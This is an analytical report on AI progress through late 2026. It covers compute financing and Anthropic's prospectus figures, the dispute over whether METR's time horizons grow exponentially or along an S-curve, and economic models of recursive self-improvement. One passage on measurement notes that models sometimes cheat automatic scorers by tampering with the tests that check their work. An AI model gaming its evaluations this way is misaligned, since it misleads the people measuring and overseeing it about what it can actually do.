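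### The financing loop

More capable AI models bring in revenue. Developers use that revenue, and money raised on the expectation of more, to pay for the compute that makes their models more capable still. The same loop kept Moore's law going, but spending on AI compute grows much faster. To quadruple its compute every year, a developer must spend about 2.7 times as much each year as the year before. If its revenue grows more slowly than that, investors have to cover a widening gap.

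Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has so far cleared that bar easily. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times the level of a year earlier. These figures come from the prospectus for the company's November share sale. Companies are legally liable for what they state in a prospectus, so the figures are much more reliable than the earlier leaks. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026) adds an annualised rate of $81 billion at the end of October, which is less certain because it scales up a short period and assumes that customers keep buying.

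OpenAI's revenue is less certain. Its finance chief said annualised revenue was above $20 billion for 2025. In September 2026, Axios reported a figure of nearly $70 billion, but relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until next year, so it has not yet had to publish a prospectus.

Anthropic's costs are also consistent with a continuing loop in which revenue pays for more computing. In the first half of 2026 it spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months, $94.3 billion was an accounting loss from the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares.

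Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, however. Revenue grew to 2.5 times its first-quarter level in the second quarter, then rose only about 47% in the third. At that quarterly rate, revenue would still grow more than fourfold in a year. The company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, then lost $567 million in the third.

The spending depends more on expected revenue than on actual revenue. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of commitments for computing and infrastructure, with some $70 billion due within a year. The total equals eleven years of revenue at October's rate. The Indian Express cites a *New York Times* tally of $807 billion. Some of the agreements are conditional, so the final bill could be lower. But if revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could not pay for these commitments out of its own business.

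The large technology firms are also spending nearly all the cash their operations generate. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment and generated $498 billion from operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish report. Spending had risen by 93% in a year, while cash from operations had risen by only 24%. Until 2026, these firms could pay for the boom themselves. If spending keeps growing faster than cash from operations, they will have to draw on reserves, borrow or sell new shares.

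Shareholders have reacted to the spending. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four firms lost $900 billion of market value on the day after their October results, and that only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow, the cash left after investment. Three weeks later, Anthropic nevertheless raised $81 billion from the public, the most ever in a first sale of shares, and $26 billion from companies including Nvidia and Google.

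### The case that the loop breaks

Storm argued in April 2026 that the AI boom was a bubble in its final stage. He expected developers' costs to keep growing faster than their revenue, cheap Chinese models to start a price war, and lenders to data centres to run into trouble. Most of all, he thought AI would raise productivity too little to justify the spending, partly because people must check and correct its output. He also objected to circular deals. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank and committed to buying computing power from the first two.

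The prospectus contradicts Storm on costs, at least for Anthropic. He cited an estimate that the company spent between $3 and $20 for every dollar of revenue. In the second quarter, its revenue rose by 1,368% from a year earlier, while its computing costs rose by 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Storm's point about circular deals is stronger. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, and both sell it computing power. Such deals can finance a real business, as when a manufacturer lends customers money to buy its machines, but they also concentrate losses if final customers spend less than expected. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, so most of its demand probably comes from outside these deals.

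His argument about productivity is still unsettled, because firms can keep buying a tool for years before they learn whether it is worth the money. The surveys in the previous section found few measured gains so far. It is also uncertain whether households would still have the income to buy what automated firms produce.

Toby Ord questions how much additional compute improves models. He pointed out in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that by Kaplan's original fit, halving a model's loss takes about a million times as much compute. Since 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that a 10,000-fold increase in this kind of training helped about as much as letting a model compute 100 times longer on each answer. Developers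 could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget, but they can't afford another 10,000-fold increase once it is a large part.

Ord therefore concludes that this kind of scaling is close to its effective limit. His estimate depends on a few charts from one company, and the ECI was still rising at its usual pace in November 2026. But by his reasoning, progress could look steady until a cheap source of improvement runs out.

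### What a slowdown would do to capability

Even if the best models stopped improving, a given level of ability would keep getting cheaper. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues report in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that the smallest model that can solve a given hard problem has been halving in size every three months. So AI could still spread through the economy for years. Falling prices also threaten the financing loop, since a developer that stops improving its models soon has to compete with much cheaper models that are just as capable.

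Computing power would keep growing even if spending on new chips levelled off. At the recent rate of improvement, a constant budget buys 49% more performance each year, though this is far slower than fivefold growth.

Better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithms have multiplied the effect of training compute by about 3.5 a year. They argue that this would slow too, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Their measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Their model has two equations:

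Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A the efficiency of algorithms, C training compute and E the compute used for experiments. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a longer horizon, and β and λ are positive constants. Because β is positive, ideas get harder to find, so algorithms would improve more slowly than exponentially if E stayed fixed. If E grows exponentially, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

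From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while OpenAI's research and training compute also grew at a constant rate. In this model, both can be true only if F is a power law, which makes the horizon's growth rate proportional to that of compute. The two rates were nearly equal, so if spending went flat and compute doubled only every 1.7 years, the horizon would eventually double about as often.

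Whitfill and his co-authors applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slow growth. O'Neill and colleagues extend the past trend for 80% success and find that models in 2030 would handle tasks about 5,000 times as demanding as those GPT-4 could handle. Their extrapolation implicitly assumes that someone keeps paying for the compute.

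The evidence for proportional growth is suggestive. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the horizon rose roughly as a power of training compute over four orders of magnitude. The rise levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute, but less so when they allowed for how well each model's size matched its training data. They do not consider two families decisive. The model also assumes that compute, not the supply of researchers, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out an explosion driven by AI researchers working on software alone.

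Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, count against strict proportionality. Since OpenAI introduced them in September 2024, the ECI of the best models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without this method. Epoch AI reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute. The new models use more compute when they answer, which still costs money. But they show that a change of method can speed up progress without faster growth in training compute, and a similar change could offset a slowdown in compute for a few years.

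## Whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows exponentially or along an S-curve

Whitfill's forecasts in the previous section start from a time horizon that has grown exponentially. The data come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that METR's figures also fitted an S-curve with its steepest point in June 2025. Within months, newer models had exceeded the limit that this S-curve implied. But they were also almost too capable for METR's tests to measure, which makes it much harder to tell whether growth has slowed since.

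### How METR measures a time horizon

Every model from 2019 would have scored zero on a test hard enough to challenge a model from 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that developers therefore keep replacing their tests, and that scores on the old and new ones can't be joined into one long trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates each task by how long a person takes to complete it, which puts tests of very different difficulty on one scale.

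The researchers collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and the researchers defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For 21 tasks, they estimated the time themselves.

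Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. They then plotted the logarithm of h against each model's release date and drew a straight line through the points. The line fitted well, and its slope meant that h doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

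| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
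| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

The figures from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 use a set of tasks that METR revised in January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so the figures here for the later models may be slightly too high.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

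### Horizons at 50% and 80% success

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so METR also calculates the horizon at 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found that it is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the ratio is five, β in the formula is about 0.86, and a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. On the same curve, its 95% horizon would be about four minutes, but this is an extrapolation, because METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates with confidence.

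The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. This is a strong objection to treating the horizon as the length of job a company could hand over to AI, but it matters less for the shape of the trend. In the original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as often as the 50% horizon, so requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon but barely changes its growth rate.

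The 80% horizon, being lower, also remains measurable for longer. In *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, tdo (2025) gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's at four hours. The horizon therefore doubled more than three times in about eight months, or once every 75 days. Some of the gain comes from a change of tasks between the two measurements. If the new tasks raised GPT-5's 80% horizon by as much as its 50% horizon, each doubling took about 92 days. Either way, growth had not slowed by the spring of 2026, at a level where METR still had plenty of harder tasks.

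### Why the doubling times differ

METR (2026) calculated three doubling times for its new set of tasks, and they lead to very different forecasts. In the last column, the horizon grows from 16 hours to 167 hours, a month of human work.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 15 months |
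| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |

Most of the difference comes from the period each line covers. The line from 2019 averages slow early growth with faster recent growth, which began roughly when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Even in the original data, o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain.

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2024, the old set gave a doubling time of 109 days and the new one 89. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of two later models, GPT-5 by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Kwa and colleagues saw a larger effect when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, another collection of programming problems.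 The horizon doubled about every 70 days on those problems, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models of the same period.

METR assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption in a statistical reanalysis and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, which suggests that some of the apparent acceleration also comes from human time being a poor measure of difficulty in that range.

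But it cannot explain all of the acceleration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of one hour, was already past the easy stretch, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours less than a year later, a doubling time of 97 days. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were only five hours, the lower end of its interval, the doubling time would be 149 days, still well below 196 days.

The faster pace may not extend to every kind of work. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check answers automatically.

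### Whether growth is faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. They argue that long tasks mostly need the same skills as one another. A person who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month project, so going from one month to two should be easier than going from one hour to two. This would make growth hyperbolic. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months.

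Fithian's result is evidence against this argument, at least for the task lengths he could study. Above 30 minutes, each doubling in length made tasks harder for the models by about the same amount. That pattern could still change for tasks that take several months.

The time series does not clearly support hyperbolic growth either. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. Doubling times are shorter in later periods, but either a hyperbola or a single speed-up around 2024, followed by steady exponential growth, would produce this pattern. Under a hyperbola, doubling times would have kept shrinking after the speed-up. Between successive models in the first table, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, they were 50, 137, 188 and 62 days, which shows no clear trend.

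*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, forecast a faster-than-exponential curve. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that the curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, and took GPT-5's 25 minutes in August as strong evidence against it. No model reached four hours by December, but Claude Mythos Preview did a few months later, so the forecast was more accurate than it had seemed. Since then, the curve has risen much faster than the models have improved. According to Naam, it reaches tasks of several months by November 2026, while Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates 30 to 40 hours for the best models. The gap is large, although Todd's figure is much less certain than a direct measurement because he inferred it from Anthropic's own capability index.

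### The case for an S-curve

The challenge from the University of Pennsylvania came from the opposite direction. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's original results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁·d + δ₂)))

where d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. METR had tried a logistic curve too, but had found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and her co-authors found one on 6 June 2025. In their reading, the steep rise since late 2024 was the nearly straight middle of the S.

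They then proposed a reason for the shape. An AI system's horizon, in their second model, is the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

Here b is the ability of the base model, which comes from training on large amounts of data, and r is the quality of its reasoning. For models that do not reason at length before answering, r is zero. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes. Both b and r follow S-curves. In the fit, the inflection point for base ability falls on 21 November 2024, just after the first reasoning model was released, and the one for reasoning falls on 6 June 2026. On this account, base models stopped improving quickly because scaling them had become too expensive, reasoning then kept the total rising, and the total will level off too unless there is another breakthrough.

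The part about expense is doubtful, because cost had not yet ended the scaling. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, although some of it moved into reinforcement learning.

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which any number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together. With two curves, the product grows like e^(2x), where x is time, before the first inflection point and like e^x between the two. After the second, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and all of it. With more curves, growth slows in more steps. A trend can therefore look roughly exponential for years while the technologies behind it level off one after another, and then stop.

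The theorem makes a plateau after exponential growth plausible, but it isn't evidence that one is coming. A product of finitely many quantities with ceilings must itself have a ceiling, just as Jin's sum of logistic curves had to flatten. The simplified model in the proof also doesn't match METR's data, because its percentage growth rate can only fall, whereas growth in the measured horizon sped up after 2024. The model fitted to the data can speed up because reasoning starts at zero and switches on partway through, a feature the proof leaves out.

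### Why minutes and logarithms give different answers

Ge and colleagues compared their curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between each curve and the measured horizons. A lower error means a closer fit. The last column gives its square root, which is easier to interpret because it is in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
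| Base × reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Base × reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

Squared error in minutes, by which the S-curve seems to fit much better, depends almost entirely on the newest models. If a curve gave every model half its measured horizon, the squared error would be about 7 for GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in the original data, and about 7,500 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had 173 minutes. The newer model would count a thousand times as much for the same proportional error, and GPT-2, with a horizon of two seconds, would hardly count at all. METR instead fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so that an error by a factor of two counts equally for every model.

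So the S-curve's inflection point depends mainly on a handful of models from 2025, whose horizons rose in nearly a straight line when measured in minutes. METR's line also has to fit the preceding six years. That is probably the main reason one logistic fit has its inflection point in June 2025 and the other has it far in the future.

Choosing between minutes and logarithms raises the same problem of units as the chess ratings did, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay, argues that no measure of AI capability avoids it. For fitting these data, though, logarithms are the better choice because METR's errors are proportional to its estimates. In the original data, the interval ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, in both cases from about half the estimate to twice it. A fit in minutes treats both estimates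 as if they were accurate to within the same number of minutes.

Another problem with the error table is that its results largely reflect what each curve was fitted to. The researchers chose the single S-curve to minimise the same error that the table uses to rank the curves. METR's exponential minimised a different quantity, and the researchers fitted the combined models to successes and failures on individual tasks. This explains why the combined exponential model, in the bottom row, has more than eight times the error of METR's curve, even though it becomes a plain exponential when γ₂ is zero and so should, at its best, do at least as well.

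The typical errors are also much smaller than the uncertainty in the data. A curve may come within 5 minutes of each point, but the interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, and METR's revision in January 2026 changed GPT-5's estimated horizon by 76 minutes. The measurement errors are partly correlated, since a set of unusually easy tasks would raise every model's estimated horizon, but the revision moved the estimates for old and new models in opposite directions.

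Ge and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote that the comparison was unfair because the methods differed, and that their models had more parameters and had not been tested on new data. They had not validated the assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply together, and they had split progress into only two components. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and offered the S-curve as an alternative worth considering.

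### The four-hour ceiling

Newer models can test the single S-curve's prediction of a ceiling on task length. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so if the curve had reached its inflection point by then, its ceiling is about four hours at most.

METR published a horizon of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. The paper is dated seven weeks later but does not include that model. Its confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to 21, so this result alone could not refute the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, five hours, was above the curve's ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

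The S-curve does not fit even after allowing for the change of tasks. If the new tasks raised every recent horizon by 55%, as they did GPT-5's, the curve's ceiling would rise to about six hours, which is inside the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 but far below 16 hours. The claim that the horizon had passed its inflection point in June 2025 is therefore wrong, at least for the kind of tasks METR uses.

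A later plateau remains possible. If the inflection point had come in the spring of 2026, at 16 hours, the ceiling of a logistic curve would be twice that, 32 hours, and no measurement made by then would rule it out. METR rejects logistic fits because small differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it also means that the good fit of an exponential is not evidence against a ceiling.

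The combined model of base ability and reasoning is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's original line until about 3 July 2026, then begins to level off. Starting from GPT-2's two seconds and doubling every 196 days, we estimate that both forecasts were about four and a half hours for February 2026 and just under eight for July. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview were well above that, so the combined model and METR's seven-month doubling time were both too pessimistic even before the predicted plateau. The levelling-off is the most important part of the forecast, but it falls in a period when the best models were already at the limit of METR's tests.

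### Measuring beyond 16 hours

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results gave little evidence of where its ability ended. Its interval therefore stretched to 66 hours, and Lee thought the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

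The January revision more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Timing long tasks is expensive because it means paying skilled people for days of work that they may not finish.

The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* how much errors in the human completion times could matter. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all horizons by the same factor doesn't change how fast they double. An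 error that grows with task length, however, would distort the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check for such an error.

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a broader criticism, arguing that the sample of people is small and biased and that the tasks are too unrealistic to show much about whether AI can replace workers. The choice of people does matter. When Kwa and colleagues tested some real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A two-hour task for a contractor might therefore take an insider 7 to 24 minutes, and AI performance matched the contractors' times. Results from actual work are also lower. Naam estimates that models reach 80% success only on research tasks of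 about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on its tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. These gaps are strong reasons not to treat the horizon as a measure of AI's ability to replace workers, but a constant gap would not change the growth rate.

Cheating is another source of uncertainty. A model can satisfy an automatic scorer without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the test that checks its work. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Suppose a model passes 60% of tasks of a given length, and a fifth of those passes are cheating. If METR counts the cheating runs as failures, the success rate drops to 48%, and with a β of 0.86 the horizon falls by more than 40%. In June 2026, how METR scored cheating affected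 its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR did not regard the figures as robust. Its tracker still had no entry for the model in August.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new round of evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes tasks far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. This counts against a general plateau in the summer of 2026, when the combined model had predicted that growth would begin to level off. However, the tasks changed at the same time, so this is not a clean test of that prediction.

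The models did much worse on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such work because no program can check the answer, so AI's judgement could improve more slowly than its coding. But poor results don't imply slow growth. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR would have to repeat the judgement tasks with later models to find out whether that is still true.

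## Models of AI research that feeds on itself

People did most of the research behind METR's curve. If AI systems take over that work, a better system can speed up research on the next one, and progress may no longer keep its old pace. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Economists have since worked out the conditions under which it would, and current estimates are close enough to the boundary between explosion and no explosion that changing one assumption can reverse the prediction.

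### The condition for an explosion

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A gives the same capability from half the computing power. Research effort, R, raises the growth rate of A with exponent a. Past progress lowers it with exponent b, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first:

(dA/dt)/A = c·R^a / A^b

While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

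(dA/dt)/A = c·A^(a−b)

This is the growth equation from the first section with p = 1 + a − b. Growth is hyperbolic if a is larger than b, exponential if they are equal, and slower than exponential if a is smaller.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes three months. With a = 1 and b = 2, the growth rate halves at each doubling, so the next two doublings take 6 and 12 months. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10.2 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but each doubling of A also doubles the number of AI researchers. When b is 0.5, maintaining the same growth rate after a doubling takes only 1.4 times as much effort, so growth speeds up. When b is 2, it takes four times as much, so growth slows down.

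The constant c changes the speed of growth but not its type. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction in a related model, where more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. A system can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. Rapid progress is therefore only weak evidence for an explosion, and a steady trend does little to rule one out.

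A feedback loop also doesn't guarantee an explosion. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that evolution has such a loop, since a fitter species grows in number and so has more chances of a useful mutation, yet no biological singularity followed. In a CITP post, Felten considered an especially weak loop, in which a machine's intelligence rises at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. After time T, that intelligence has grown only like T·log(T), which is barely faster than linear growth.

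### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that AI does all the research. If people must still do a tenth of the work, and nothing can replace their hours, research can never become more than ten times faster. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that the part of research that AI can automate is too narrow for runaway self-improvement.

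Each cycle of the loop also takes time, because developers must train an improved system before it can do research. Toby Ord calls this the generation time, and shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth cannot reach a mathematical singularity unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. In the example with b = 0.5, if no doubling could take less than a month, the doubling time would fall to that limit within eight months and stay there. Growth would then be exponential, with no singularity, but still about 4,000-fold a year.

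Some improvements have a low ceiling. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can improve it more than twofold. They also consider software with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. The other part would then limit overall progress, as Baumol's slow sectors limit an economy's growth, and AI would cause only a temporary growth spurt.

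### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Most ideas in AI research need testing, and a test usually means training a model. A million AI researchers may therefore have to wait for the same chips. How much this slows research depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power for experiments. The table shows how much total research effort rises when the number of researchers grows while computing power for experiments stays fixed, assuming both inputs start with equal weight.

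| Elasticity | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding researchers can never more than double the effort. The software loop must then fizzle out unless b is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. But in that case, human researchers alone would have been enough for an explosion. With an elasticity of exactly 1 and equal weights, an explosion requires a to be more than twice b. Above 1, the simple condition holds again, and a only has to exceed b.

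Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing became far cheaper relative to wages. The companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would make the two inputs good substitutes.

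In a second specification, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a company could afford, because realistic experiments need more computing power as those models grow. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. That suggests they couldn't replace experiments with more researchers. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

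The second specification describes the work more realistically, and Whitfill and Wu note that if the first were right, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. But the second also depends more on an assumption. For lack of data, they set research computing at one third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is very different, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the elasticity, but a change in the ratio over time could, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it changed.

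AI researchers might also get more out of the same chips by learning from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. This is a one-time gain, so for the feedback to continue, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and his co-authors avoided having to settle the elasticity. They asked how much research effort rises for each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI, and how large that rise would have to be for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. Their condition is a product of three terms:

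returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of software progress > 1

The returns to research are the ratio a/b. In the long run, as in Whitfill's model of a compute slowdown, this equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues took both to have roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1. Tripling training compute adds about seven points on the ECI, and they assumed that tripling software efficiency adds the same. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must in turn triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

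They estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from early 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. On these figures, the loop would have to be about 1.8 times stronger.

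In September 2026, Naam estimated a much larger shortfall, writing that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure, and estimates of software progress also vary. As a rough check, the table uses the Cunningham condition to show how many times stronger the loop would have to be under different combinations of these estimates, assuming that research effort triples each year and that the productivity gain came over the same 16 points.

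| Gain in research productivity | Software improves 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| 2 times | 4.3 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 times | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

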